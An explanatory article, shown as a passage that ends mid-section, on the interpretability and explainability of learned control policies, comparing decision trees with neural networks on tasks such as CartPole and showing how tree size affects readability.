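# Interpretability and explainability of learned decision policies, and how model size affects them

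## Learned policies and decision trees

A learned policy is a rule, acquired by training, that determines what a machine does in each situation. Control engineers call it a controller. A thermostat follows a similar rule, written by an engineer, that anyone can read: heat when the room is below 19 degrees, otherwise stay off. A learned policy may be just as plain, or it may consist of thousands of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Researchers in interpretability and explainability study how far people can read such rules and understand the resulting behaviour. How far they can depends a good deal on the size of the rule.

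### States, actions and rewards

Most of the policies in this literature come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The usual first example is CartPole. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a page in the documentation of a standard library of test tasks, describes a pole attached by a free hinge to a cart that slides along a frictionless track. At every step the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each step earns a reward of 1. The run, or episode, ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees from the vertical, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

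Researchers model a task like this as a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, T, R). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything that affects what happens next. CartPole's state therefore includes the two velocities, because the angle alone does not show whether a leaning pole is falling or recovering.

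A policy π maps each state to an action, a = π(s). Some policies instead give a probability for each action, and the agent samples one from those probabilities. The return is the total reward over an episode, R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + …, and measures a policy's performance. In CartPole, the return is the number of steps before the episode ends, up to a maximum of 500, and the pass mark is 475.

The value V(s) is an agent's expected return from state s if it follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is its expected return if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The differences in Q between actions show how much the choice matters. When the pole is upright and almost still, a competent policy can correct a wrong push at the next step, so the two pushes have nearly equal Q-values, but when the pole is at 11 degrees and falling, a wrong push ends the episode. An optimal policy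 has the highest value any policy can reach, and an ε-optimal policy has a value within ε of it.

### How a neural network represents a policy

For a task with few states, a policy can be a table with one row per state. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, describe automatically constructed controllers whose tables may have millions of rows and so little structure that even domain experts cannot understand them. A complete table is impossible for CartPole because its four quantities vary continuously.

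A neural network avoids this difficulty by computing the action from the state. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, treat a network with two layers of 64 units as standard. For CartPole, each unit in the first layer multiplies the four state numbers by its own four weights, adds another number, and passes the sum through a function that squeezes it between −1 and 1. Each unit in the second layer does the same with the 64 results of the first. Two output units then combine the second layer's results into a score for each push, and the network chooses the push with the higher score. The network has 5 × 64 + 65 × 64 + 65 × 2 = 4,610 adjustable numbers. Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, report 9,155 for their CartPole agent, which is consistent with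 one such network for the policy and a second, needed only in training, that estimates V.

Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. In Q-learning, the network estimates Q for every action, and the policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. After each step the algorithm corrects the estimate for the action just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

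Here r is the reward received, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, α sets the size of the correction, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The deep Q-network (DQN) is the neural version of this method. Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. They run the current policy, estimate whether each action turned out better or worse than the policy's usual result from that state, and shift the weights to make the better actions more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adds a limit on how much the policy gains from any one large shift. Many decision trees begin as imitations of a network trained with DQN or PPO.

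Anyone can print the trained network's weights and recompute any action, but no part of the printout corresponds to a condition such as "the pole leans left". Every unit in the first layer feeds every unit in the second, and the effect of any one weight on the final scores changes with the state, so nobody can explain what a weight does without considering the others.

When the state has only two numbers, one can draw a map of the policy. Engelhardt and colleagues did this for MountainCar, a task in which a weak engine must rock a car out of a valley and the state consists of the car's position and velocity. The map of their neural policy was needlessly complicated, with patches of unexpected action in regions that the car never visits. Such maps are helpful, but they do not extend to CartPole's four-dimensional state or to larger ones.

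### The decision tree as a policy

A decision tree is a policy that chooses an action by applying yes-or-no tests to features of the state. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) describes the procedure, which starts at the top node, called the root. If a node holds a test, the next node is its left child when the answer is yes and its right child when the answer is no. This continues until it reaches a leaf, a node that holds an action instead of a test, and the policy outputs that action. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) describes each leaf as an "abstract state" because the policy treats every state that reaches it the same way, even if those states differ in other respects.

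The following tree for CartPole has three tests. Its thresholds are illustrative round numbers, not learned values. Angles are in radians, and negative values mean left.

- Root: is the pole's angle at most 0?
  - If yes: is its angular velocity at most 0.3? If yes, push left. If no, push right.
  - If no: is its angular velocity at most −0.3? If yes, push left. If no, push right.

The policy pushes the cart towards the side on which the pole leans, so that the base moves back under the top. If the pole is already swinging back towards the vertical faster than 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) a second, the policy pushes the cart the other way to slow the pole down.

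The sample starting state in Gymnasium's documentation has cart position 0.036, cart velocity −0.089, pole angle −0.056 and angular velocity −0.063. The tree's root tests whether the pole angle is at most 0, which it is, so the state goes left. The next node tests whether the angular velocity is at most 0.3. It is, so the state reaches a leaf whose action is to push left. The pole was leaning about three degrees to the left and falling further, so pushing left is sensible.

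The tree has three test nodes and four leaves, seven nodes in all. Its depth is 2, because the longest path from root to leaf passes through two tests. Any tree of yes-or-no tests has one more leaf than it has tests, so a tree with four leaves always has seven nodes. Reports may give the "size" of such a tree as four or seven, depending on whether they count only the leaves or all the nodes, so it helps to check which count an author uses.

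Trained trees of about this size can perform well on CartPole. Vos and Verwer obtained near-optimal returns with a four-leaf tree, and described its four paths in words, according to which way the pole leaned and which way it was turning. Demirović and colleagues systematically searched trees no more than three tests deep and found some that kept the pole up for 10,000 steps, twenty times the standard episode. These results do not show that the illustrative tree above would work, since it does not test the cart's position or velocity. A policy that ignores the cart may hold the pole upright and still lose the episode by drifting off the end of the track. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems in the field, reproduces a learned tree with the same limitation, which uses only the pole's angle and velocity.

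Each test in the example compares one feature with one threshold, which limits the boundaries the tree can represent. *CDT* (2020), a paper on a tree variant called the cascading decision tree, quotes a rule of thumb for CartPole, which is to push right if 3θ + θ̇ is above 0 and left otherwise, where θ is the pole's angle and θ̇ is its angular velocity. For the sample state, the sum is about −0.23, and both the rule and the tree push left. For a pole at −0.02 that is swinging right at 0.2, the sum is 0.14, so the rule pushes right, but the tree still pushes left. The rule's boundary between the two actions is a slanted line, which a tree with single-feature tests can only approximate with a staircase. Finer steps require more tests.

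An oblique tree avoids the staircase by testing a weighted sum of features. Engelhardt and colleagues solved CartPole with a single oblique test, which has seven adjustable numbers: four weights, a threshold, and an action at each of two leaves. But a tree with fewer nodes is not always easier to interpret. Engelhardt and colleagues concede that such a test is hard for people to understand, because a sum of a position, a speed and an angle has no direct physical meaning.

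### The test tasks

CartPole is the easiest of a handful of tasks on which researchers compare policies. In LunarLander, a spacecraft must land safely. Its state has eight numbers, two of which indicate whether each leg is on the ground, and the four actions are to fire the left, right or main engine, or none. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner that moves in two dimensions. Its state has 17 numbers, and at every step the policy sets six joint torques, which are continuous values. Atari video games normally give a policy raw pixels, which are hard to use in readable tests, so researchers use object-based versions that provide the positions of objects on the screen. *OCAtari* (2023) is a software framework that extracts these positions from the game's memory.

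Grid worlds are boards on which a robot moves from square to square. In an example from Kinská and colleagues, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting an obstacle, and every move carries a 10 per cent chance of sliding south. In grid worlds like this one, unlike in the other tasks, the probabilities T are known in advance. A model checker, a program that calculates exactly how likely a system is to meet a requirement, can therefore compute the best achievable result and compare any smaller policy with it.

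### Who wants to read a policy

Engineers who must approve a policy before it is used have the most obvious need to understand it. Kinská and colleagues note that engineers are reluctant to adopt controllers they cannot understand, since they can hardly maintain or certify them, and that explaining a controller also helps to check the system model from which it was derived. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, extracted a 15-node decision tree from a cart-pole policy that earned a reward of 200. The tree showed that the policy's action depended on the cart's position on the track, although the physics is the same everywhere along it, and that the policy did not treat left and right as mirror images. The simulator probably caused both quirks, because it always started the cart in a similar place and usually let the pole fall to the left first.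 Neither quirk was visible in the reward, and both suggest that the policy might fail from a different start.

People who work or live beside a machine also need to predict what its policy will do and sometimes to change it. Roth and colleagues imagine a household robot whose owner goes on a diet. If the policy is readable, the owner can edit the relevant part in the settings instead of waiting for the robot to slowly learn the new habit. The example is hypothetical, but it sets a stricter standard than inspection does, because the owner must find the right branch and predict the effect of editing it.

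Explanations also matter to the people a policy affects. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) lists accountability among the reasons for wanting intelligible policies, with accidents involving self-driving cars as the example. A pedestrian injured in such an accident wants an explanation of one action at one moment more than an explanation of the whole policy. More generally, the survey notes that an explanation that is good for a system's designer may be useless to an end-user or a legislator.

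These readers ask whether they can read a policy and whether they understand why it acts as it does. The small CartPole tree is easy to read, but nothing in its three tests explains why the threshold should be 0.3 and not 0.2, or why pushing left helps a pole that is falling left. A sentence of physics alongside the tree explained the push, and the same sentence would also help someone watching a neural network make it.

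## What interpretability and explainability mean

Interpretability is how easily a person can parse the model itself, here a policy. Explainability is how much the model, or something supplied with it, helps a person understand why it behaves as it does. The three-test tree for CartPole is highly interpretable because it is easy to parse. The accompanying sentence of physics, about moving the base of the pole back under the top, made the tree more explainable but not more interpretable, because it didn't change the tests.

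Researchers have not agreed on these or any other definitions. Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) give similar ones in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*. They define interpretability as a person's ability to follow a model's decision-making without external aids, and explainability as the ability to provide insights into its decisions even if the exact logic is too complex to trace. In their account, interpretability is a matter of degree and falls as a model grows. Past some threshold a reader needs explanations, and for very complex systems, such as large language models, even the best explanations may leave important behaviour unexplained. They don't give a number for the threshold, which they expect to vary with the reader's knowledge and experience.

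### Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, examined papers that called models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. Some concern transparency, which is how well a person understands how the model works. Others concern post-hoc explanations, which are produced after training and may be useful without revealing how the model works. Lipton distinguishes transparency of the whole model, of its parts and of the algorithm that trained it.

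A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. For the CartPole tree this takes two comparisons. For the standard network with two layers of 64 units it takes 4 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 2 = 4,480 multiplications, plus the additions and the squeezing function. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need more than twelve hours to work out the direction of one push, and an episode may last 500 steps. Each calculation is easy, so whether the network is simulatable depends on what counts as a reasonable time. Lipton concedes that this is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That leaves plenty of room for dispute, since a ten-node tree and a ten-thousand-node tree are only three orders of magnitude apart.

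The total number of nodes in a tree may grow much faster than the number of tests between the root and a leaf, so Lipton suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single output. A large tree can be simulatable in the second sense but not the first. Lipton also concludes that no class of model is intrinsically interpretable, because a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues agree in their widely used survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019). They count a neural network with a single unit as simulatable and exclude rule-based systems with too many rules.

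A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a tree node that picks out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model with anonymous or heavily engineered features is not decomposable, however small it is. The single oblique test that solves CartPole is simulatable, since anyone can add up four products, but hardly decomposable, because the sum has no direct physical meaning. Lipton warns that parts that look intuitive can still mislead. In a linear model, the weight that links vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy and immunodeficiency. A tree's tests depend on one another in a similar way. When the pole swings right at 0.1 radians a second, the CartPole tree pushes the cart left if the pole leans left and right if it leans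 right, so nobody can interpret the velocity tests without the angle test above them.

Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns the learning algorithm. For linear models, the shape of the error surface is understood, and training provably converges to a unique solution, even on unseen datasets. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep learning. For policies, this notion is independent of the others. A researcher may train a network with DQN and then distil it into a seven-node tree that anyone can simulate, but the training remains as opaque as before.

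Later authors use the term "algorithmic transparency" differently. For Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, it is mainly the user's ability to understand how the model gets from an input to an output, and mathematical analysis must be able to explore the model fully. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares models meant to be readable, also applies the term to the process from input to output. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), which proposes a method for learning tree policies, calls trees algorithmically transparent because one can verify them, that is, prove mathematically that they have some property. An author who calls a tree policy algorithmically transparent may therefore mean that its training is well understood, that people can follow how it gets from input to output, or that a computer can verify it.

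Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also nest the three notions, which Lipton does not. In their scheme, every simulatable model is decomposable, and every decomposable model is algorithmically transparent. They describe a small tree as simulatable. A larger tree is decomposable but not simulatable, because a person can understand its parts but can't evaluate the whole. An even larger tree that combines features in complex ways is only algorithmically transparent. The scheme is useful for describing the effect of size, but the nesting holds only because they require a simulatable tree to have features whose meaning is easy to understand. By Lipton's definition, a small tree with meaningless features is simulatable but not decomposable.

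Recent papers on tree policies tend to attach conditions to the claim that trees are interpretable. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* says that a tree policy is simulatable if it is small enough and decomposable if its inputs are interpretable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable. A depth limit restricts the work needed for one output, but it keeps the whole tree small only if the limit is low, since a tree with just ten tests on each path can have 1,024 leaves.

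### Properties and procedures

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues draw the best-known distinction between interpretability and explainability. They call interpretability a passive characteristic of a model, the level at which it makes sense to a human observer, and explainability an active one, covering any action or procedure by which a model clarifies its internal functions. They add that explainability always depends on the audience, because people differ in which details they need and what they find clear. They do not apply the distinction consistently, since their glossary also defines interpretability as an ability to explain, which sounds active.

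*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* applies the distinction to policies but changes the meaning of explainability. Interpretability is still a passive quality of the model, while explainability becomes an external procedure, usually carried out after training, that gives insight into the model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues write as if the model did the explaining, whereas in the survey's version a person or a second program does it. The survey's version better describes what happens when a researcher trains a decision tree to imitate a network.

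The survey also says that interpretability seems to provide a mechanistic understanding of parts and processes, whereas explainability mostly provides a functional understanding of goals and purposes. But it adds that a person who thoroughly understands a decision can say what would have happened in a different state, which requires some knowledge of the mechanism.

Some parts of a learning system can be readable while others are not. The survey separates the system's inputs, its model of the environment and of the reward, and its decision-making, and notes that Lipton's notions may apply differently to each. For instance, a policy for an Atari game may be a short tree that tests the positions of objects on the screen, while an unreadable neural network extracts those positions from the pixels. Someone reading the tree can see how the policy uses the positions, but not that the network has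 mistaken one object for another.

The working definition of explainability is broader than the survey's because the model itself may provide the help. A readable tree can therefore contribute to both interpretability and explainability. Roth and colleagues contrasted their trees with after-the-fact explanations because the tree that a person reads is also the policy that performs the task.

### What, how and why

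An account of a policy may state what it does, how it arrives at an action or why it takes that action, and "why" can mean several things. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviews what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation and defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Miller considers these questions harder than questions about what happened or how, because they require imagining events that did not occur. They are also contrastive, meaning that people usually want to know why one event happened instead of another that they expected, which Miller calls the foil.

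From the CartPole tree, a reader can directly answer the contrastive question of why the policy pushes one way and not the other. In the sample state from the previous section, the pole leans slightly left and is falling left, and the policy pushes left. It would have pushed right if the pole had been swinging right faster than 0.3 radians a second, or leaning right with the same angular velocity.

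Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes "how come?" from "what for?". Planets are spherical because of physics and serve no purpose by being so, whereas ball bearings are spherical because their designers wanted them to roll. The path through the tree answers "how come the policy pushed left?" but does not explain the purpose of the push. The remark about bringing the base under the top of the pole answers "what for?".

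Neither answer explains why the threshold is 0.3. For a trained tree, the reason would lie in the training data and the learning algorithm. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, treat explanations that include such reasons as a separate depth. An "attribute" explanation describes how a model used the features of the present case. A "model" explanation also covers how training and background knowledge produced the model, and they thought researchers had largely forgotten this kind. Their example is an autonomous military agent that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know which features led to the mistake, but an account of the training might also suggest where else the agent will make the same mistake.

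Miller separates explanation from justification, which shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. The sentence of physics is a justification. It would be true of any policy that pushes left when the pole falls left, including one that does so partly because of the cart's position. Bastani and colleagues found that kind of dependence in their cart-pole policy, and an engineer who relied on the physics alone would have missed it.

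### Whole policies and single actions

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) defines two further contrasts, which are standard in the field and independent of each other. A global explanation concerns a model's behaviour in general, while a local explanation concerns a single output. A post-hoc method works on a model after training, while an ante-hoc method makes the model understandable by design. Writers on reinforcement learning usually say "intrinsic" when people can read the policy without a separate explanation.

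| | Whole policy (global) | One action (local) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Reading an entire tree policy | Reading the tests on one path of the tree |
| Post-hoc | Training a small tree to imitate a network | Scoring how much each feature of the state influenced the network's action |

Many claims about interpretability do not specify whether they concern a single action or the whole policy. A policy may be interpretable enough to explain one action to an injured pedestrian, but not enough for an engineer who has to approve the whole policy.

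Model-agnostic explanation methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any policy, while model-specific methods depend on the model's internal structure. Mumuni and Mumuni note that a post-hoc explanation may be unfaithful, because it need not reflect how the model actually produced the output.

### Kinds of model and actual models

Decision trees are considered interpretable as a kind of model, but individual trees can be hard to understand. Mumuni and Mumuni rank rule sets, trees and linear models as the most interpretable families, and Kinská and colleagues place trees among the most explainable ways of representing a controller. Yet Kinská and colleagues built their tool because trees for large systems, or for systems with many special cases, become too complex for people to understand. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards a Research Community in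 Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that trees that imitate neural networks have the same problem, because they often need many nodes to reproduce the network's behaviour.

A decision tree of any size has two advantages over a neural network. A person can always trace a single path through it and, if the features are meaningful, understand each test on its own. But judging whether a person could understand the whole tree requires counting the nodes in that particular tree.

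### Four policies

The definitions are easier to compare on particular policies. The simplest is a small tree with meaningful features, such as the seven-node tree for CartPole. A person can simulate it, understand each test and predict the action in any state. Roth and colleagues note that a person can understand the behaviour of a reasonably sized tree with labelled features without watching it run. The CartPole tree is as interpretable as a policy can be, and it explains its actions in the "how come" sense. It does not explain what the actions are for or where the thresholds came from.

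Renaming "pole angle" and "angular velocity" to x₃ and x₄ changes neither the tree's size nor its actions. A reader can still check that −0.056 is at most 0 and −0.063 is at most 0.3, and arrive at "push left", but will learn nothing about poles. The tree is still simulatable in Lipton's sense but no longer decomposable, and its paths explain very little. The loss depends on the reader, since an engineer who knows what x₃ and x₄ measure loses nothing.

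Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*. They study tree policies that assign unemployed people in Switzerland to labour-market programmes, and they want the assignments to be statistically independent of sensitive attributes such as gender. Leaving gender out of the tree is not enough, because other features may correlate with it, so they transform those features before learning to remove the dependence. A tree trained on the transformed data tests adjusted values whose meaning is no longer clear, and they acknowledge that this compromises interpretability. To address this, they map the tree's parameters back to the original features. A measure of interpretability based only on the number of nodes would not capture the effect of either step.

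A large tree presents the opposite difficulty. In a tree with meaningful features, 1,024 leaves and ten tests on every path, anyone can trace a single decision in about a minute, and the ten tests describe exactly how the policy reached it. The tree is simulatable by Lipton's measure of work per output but not by total size, because nobody can hold a thousand leaves in mind. The owner of a household robot could trace one evening's decision to its leaf and edit that leaf, but dozens of other leaves might govern the same habit. The tree is at least partly explainable to someone who wants an account of a single action, but the list of ten tests may not be a good account of the reason for that action, because some of the tests may make no difference to it.

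The last case is a neural network with a post-hoc explanation. Lipton describes a system in which one model learns to choose actions that maximise its return, and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, learns to turn the state into a verbal explanation of the strategy. These explanations may be fluent and plausible, but Lipton points out that they may not faithfully describe the first model's decisions. An explanation of this kind doesn't change the network's interpretability. It makes the network more explainable only if it is faithful, since otherwise people learn why a human player might have made the move but nothing about the policy.

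Sheh and Monteath call such an account a post-hoc rationalisation and contrast it with an introspective explanation, which comes from the process that made the decision. They warn that a user may be unable to tell the two apart. In general, the only way to find where a rationalisation departs from the model is to test the model on more cases. They also show that an introspective explanation can be useless. A printout of a network's weights and activations is a perfectly accurate record of the decision, but no one can understand it except in trivial problems. A useful explanation therefore has to be both faithful and comprehensible. The CartPole tree is both without extra work, whereas a post-hoc method has to achieve each separately.

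### Usage across fields

Even specialists use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. Miller defines both as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Miller keeps "explanation" separate, as one way to gain that understanding, and another way is to build a system whose decisions are easier to understand in the first place. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues make much the same distinction in different words. Mumuni and Mumuni describe how the two terms differ but say they will use them interchangeably. Kohler and colleagues define interpretability as "intrinsic explainability", which makes it a kind of explainability.

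Broniatowski (2021) distinguishes the two terms differently in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, while an interpretation describes what the output means for the user's goals and values. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's computer has detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation for the driver is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

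In a medical example from the NIST report, a system estimates a 5 to 10 per cent probability that a patient's infection is bacterial and recommends no antibiotics. The explanation lists the symptoms, multiplies each by its coefficient and adds up the results. The interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance. In these terms, the path through the CartPole tree is an explanation, and the interpretation might be that the pole is about to fall. The NIST report therefore classes reading the mechanism as explanation, while the working definitions class it as interpretability.

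Broniatowski draws on psychological evidence to support his proposed vocabulary. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people form several mental representations of the same information at once, from precise "verbatim" ones to a simple "gist", and prefer to decide using the gist. People also differ in how much detail they can use. If this is right, an exact list of tests may suit a developer looking for a fault but confuse a user who needs to make a decision.

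Other authors divide the same territory in further ways:

- Rogha (2023), in *Explain To Decide*, a review of research on people who make decisions with AI assistance, assigns "why?" to interpretability and "how?" to explainability. The working definitions come closer to the reverse. Rogha reaches this conclusion just after summarising authors who define an explanation as an answer to a "why" question.
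- *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of earlier surveys, says that explainability supplies insights to an audience that needs them, and that interpretability is how far those insights make sense given what the audience already knows. Here interpretability belongs to the explanation and not to the model.
- The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose definitions Broniatowski quotes, calls a model interpretable if constraints on its form make it useful to someone or consistent with knowledge of its domain. Rudin calls a model explainable if a second, post-hoc model explains it, and argues against relying on such explanations when the stakes are high.

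Control engineers use the term "explainable" in their own way. Kinská and colleagues apply it to small trees, and describe their smaller trees as simpler explanations that leave out a controllable amount of detail. They also note that comprehensibility depends on the complexity of the tests as well as on size. If engineers install their tree in the machine, the tree is the policy, and reading it is a matter of interpretability. If they install the original table of states and actions and use the tree only to understand it, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, and it may be wrong about the states it leaves out.

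Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use "interpretability" in yet another sense, which does not imply that a policy is readable. They try to reverse-engineer trained neural networks by working out which computations the units and weights perform. People cannot readily parse these networks, so in the working terminology the findings are post-hoc explanations, though they aim to describe the mechanism itself.

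### How often researchers build readable policies

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024. It sorts methods by what they explain and how, instead of distinguishing interpretability from explainability. An explanation may cover the whole policy, a sequence of interactions between agent and environment, or one action in one state. Sequences are a useful addition to the usual contrast between global and local explanations, because people often want to know how a robot's actions over several steps led to a failure. For whole policies, the survey identifies four approaches: building a readable policy, summarising the policy, making the decision process itself readable, and analysing the policy visually.

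An algorithm learns a readable policy either directly or by imitating an opaque one. Saulières counts 54 works that use the first approach and 34 that use the second.

| Form of the policy | Learned directly | Learned by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 20 | – |
| Rules | 12 | 2 |
| Decision tree | 10 | 17 |
| Graph | 5 | 9 |
| Equation | 4 | 2 |
| Program | 3 | 5 |
| Total stated | 54 | 34 |

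The entries for imitation add up to 35, one more than the stated total. The largest entry under direct learning is hierarchical policies, in which a high-level policy chooses among low-level policies for parts of the task. Researchers developed that approach to improve performance, and Saulières counts only 12 of its 20 works as focused on interpretability. Without the other eight, the total for direct learning falls to 46. Direct learning has more works overall, but imitation is more common for decision trees, with 17 works compared with 10, so most tree policies in this literature began as copies of something else.

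Saulières classifies policies by their form, so a tree counts as readable whether it has seven nodes or seven thousand. The table therefore measures how often researchers have tried to build readable policies, not how often they have succeeded.

### Which disagreements matter

Kohler and colleagues describe the lack of definitions and of a common paradigm as the biggest challenge in interpretable reinforcement learning. Their paper announced InterpPol, a workshop on interpretable policies held at a reinforcement learning conference in 2024. The first question they listed for the workshop was how explainability differs from interpretability. They also asked how to measure a policy's interpretability without user studies, and how to compare policies of different kinds, such as a tree and a program.

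Some of the disagreement is purely verbal. A control engineer who calls a five-node tree explainable and a machine-learning researcher who calls it interpretable have the same opinion of the tree. Miller treats the words as synonyms, while Rogha associates one of them with "why", but this is also a difference in vocabulary, and a reader can translate between the two usages. A practical test is to restate a claim without either word. Similarly, Lipton asks anyone who asserts that a model is interpretable to fix a specific definition and then show that the model meets it.

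Some disagreements remain even when terms are translated, including whether an explanation has to be faithful. Sheh and Monteath argue that it depends on the purpose. For the user of a service robot, they think an explanation that the user will understand and accept may be better than a true one, provided that it fits the behaviour the user is likely to see. An investigator or a regulator needs the true reason. Lipton warns that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people may end up, deliberately or not, with plausible but misleading ones. The investigator's need is hard to dispute, but giving ordinary users untrue explanations is risky. A policy sometimes meets unexpected states, where an explanation that fits only familiar behaviour will lead the user to predict the wrong action.

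Whether short paths make a large tree understandable is also a substantive question. The answer depends on what people need to do with the tree and how well they do it, which experiments can measure. The same applies to Broniatowski's claim that different people need different kinds of account.

Interpretability is harder to measure without human readers. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes measuring it by how long a policy takes to compute an action and how much memory it occupies, because user studies are expensive and their results apply to particular users, a particular application and a particular definition. Time and memory correspond roughly to Lipton's two subtypes of simulatability, which concern the work needed to produce one output and the size of the whole model. Unlike a count of nodes, they can be used to compare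 a tree with a program or a network. But both measure only the computation. Replacing every feature name in a tree with an arbitrary symbol would leave them unchanged, even though most readers would no longer understand the policy.

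## How a decision tree becomes unreadable as it grows

A yes-or-no test has two outcomes, so adding a level of tests to a decision tree can double the number of leaves. A complete binary tree of depth d has 2^d leaves and 2^d − 1 tests, for a total of 2^(d+1) − 1 nodes, but a single decision takes only d tests. The times in this table assume that a person spends six seconds on each test.

| Depth | Leaves | Nodes | Tests for one decision | Time for one decision | Time to read every test |
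|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 3 | 18 seconds | 42 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,047 | 10 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,151 | 20 | 2 minutes | about 1,750 hours |

Going from depth 10 to depth 20 doubles the time it takes to follow one decision, but multiplies the time it takes to read the whole tree by about a thousand. At depth 20, reading the tree once would take most of a working year. Following a single decision therefore remains feasible long after reading the whole policy has become impractical.

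These times are underestimates, because a person who has read every test still has to combine them. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a CartPole policy ever pushes left when the pole leans right. In the seven-node tree, only two leaves apply when the pole leans right, and one of them pushes left. In a complete tree of depth 20 with the same test at its root, the engineer would have to check up to 524,288 leaves.

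Trees for real control problems can have hundreds of thousands of leaves. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020) used an early version of *dtControl*, the tool that Kinská and colleagues later extended, to convert ten controllers from tables into trees. When each test used a single feature, a controller for heating a ten-room building became a tree with 8,649 leaves, and an aircraft controller became one with 456,929. A tree with 456,929 leaves must have a path of at least 19 tests, though a patient person could still follow 19 tests in two minutes.

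### Whether trees are interpretable as a class

Many authors describe trees as interpretable without mentioning size. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) lists decision trees, rules and linear models as the recognised interpretable models, and Kinská and colleagues call neural networks "fundamentally less explainable" than trees. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) do mention size in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, where they call trees transparent, "especially relatively small" ones. They also say that nobody can understand a deep network without a separate explanation tool.

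The claim that decision trees are readable is much stronger for single decisions than for whole policies. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) gives the usual reason, that a tree's decision depends on a fairly short sequence of tests, each applied directly to the input. A complete tree of depth 10 contains 3,070 values: a feature and a threshold for each of its 1,023 tests, and an action for each of its 1,024 leaves. The standard CartPole network is not much larger, with 4,610 values, but it uses all of them for every decision, while the tree uses only 21.

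Every tree with reasonably short paths has this advantage, but not every such tree is readable as a whole. Lipton noted that a very small network may be easier to read in full than a huge tree. The rule of thumb for CartPole, to push right if 3θ + θ̇ is above 0, is a neural network with a single unit and two weights. Anyone can read it in full, while a tree that imitates it closely with single-feature tests needs many leaves. Researchers seldom train networks this small, so in practice the comparison rarely favours networks. Even so, a policy is not necessarily readable just because it is a tree.

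### Slanted boundaries

A tree may grow because its tests do not suit the rule it has to represent. Suppose a state has two features, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and the correct policy is to act whenever y > x. The boundary between acting and not acting is then the diagonal of a unit square, and single-feature tests can only approximate it with a staircase, as they do for the CartPole rule of thumb.

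One way to do this is to cut the square into k columns of equal width and give each column one threshold for y, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the column. Each column needs two leaves, one above the threshold and one below, so the tree has 2k leaves. Within a column, the tree is wrong on two triangles between the threshold and the diagonal. Each has two sides of length 1/(2k) and an area of 1/(8k²). Over all k columns, the errors add up to 1/(4k) of the square. Reducing the error to 1% takes 25 columns and 50 leaves, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 250 columns and 500 leaves.

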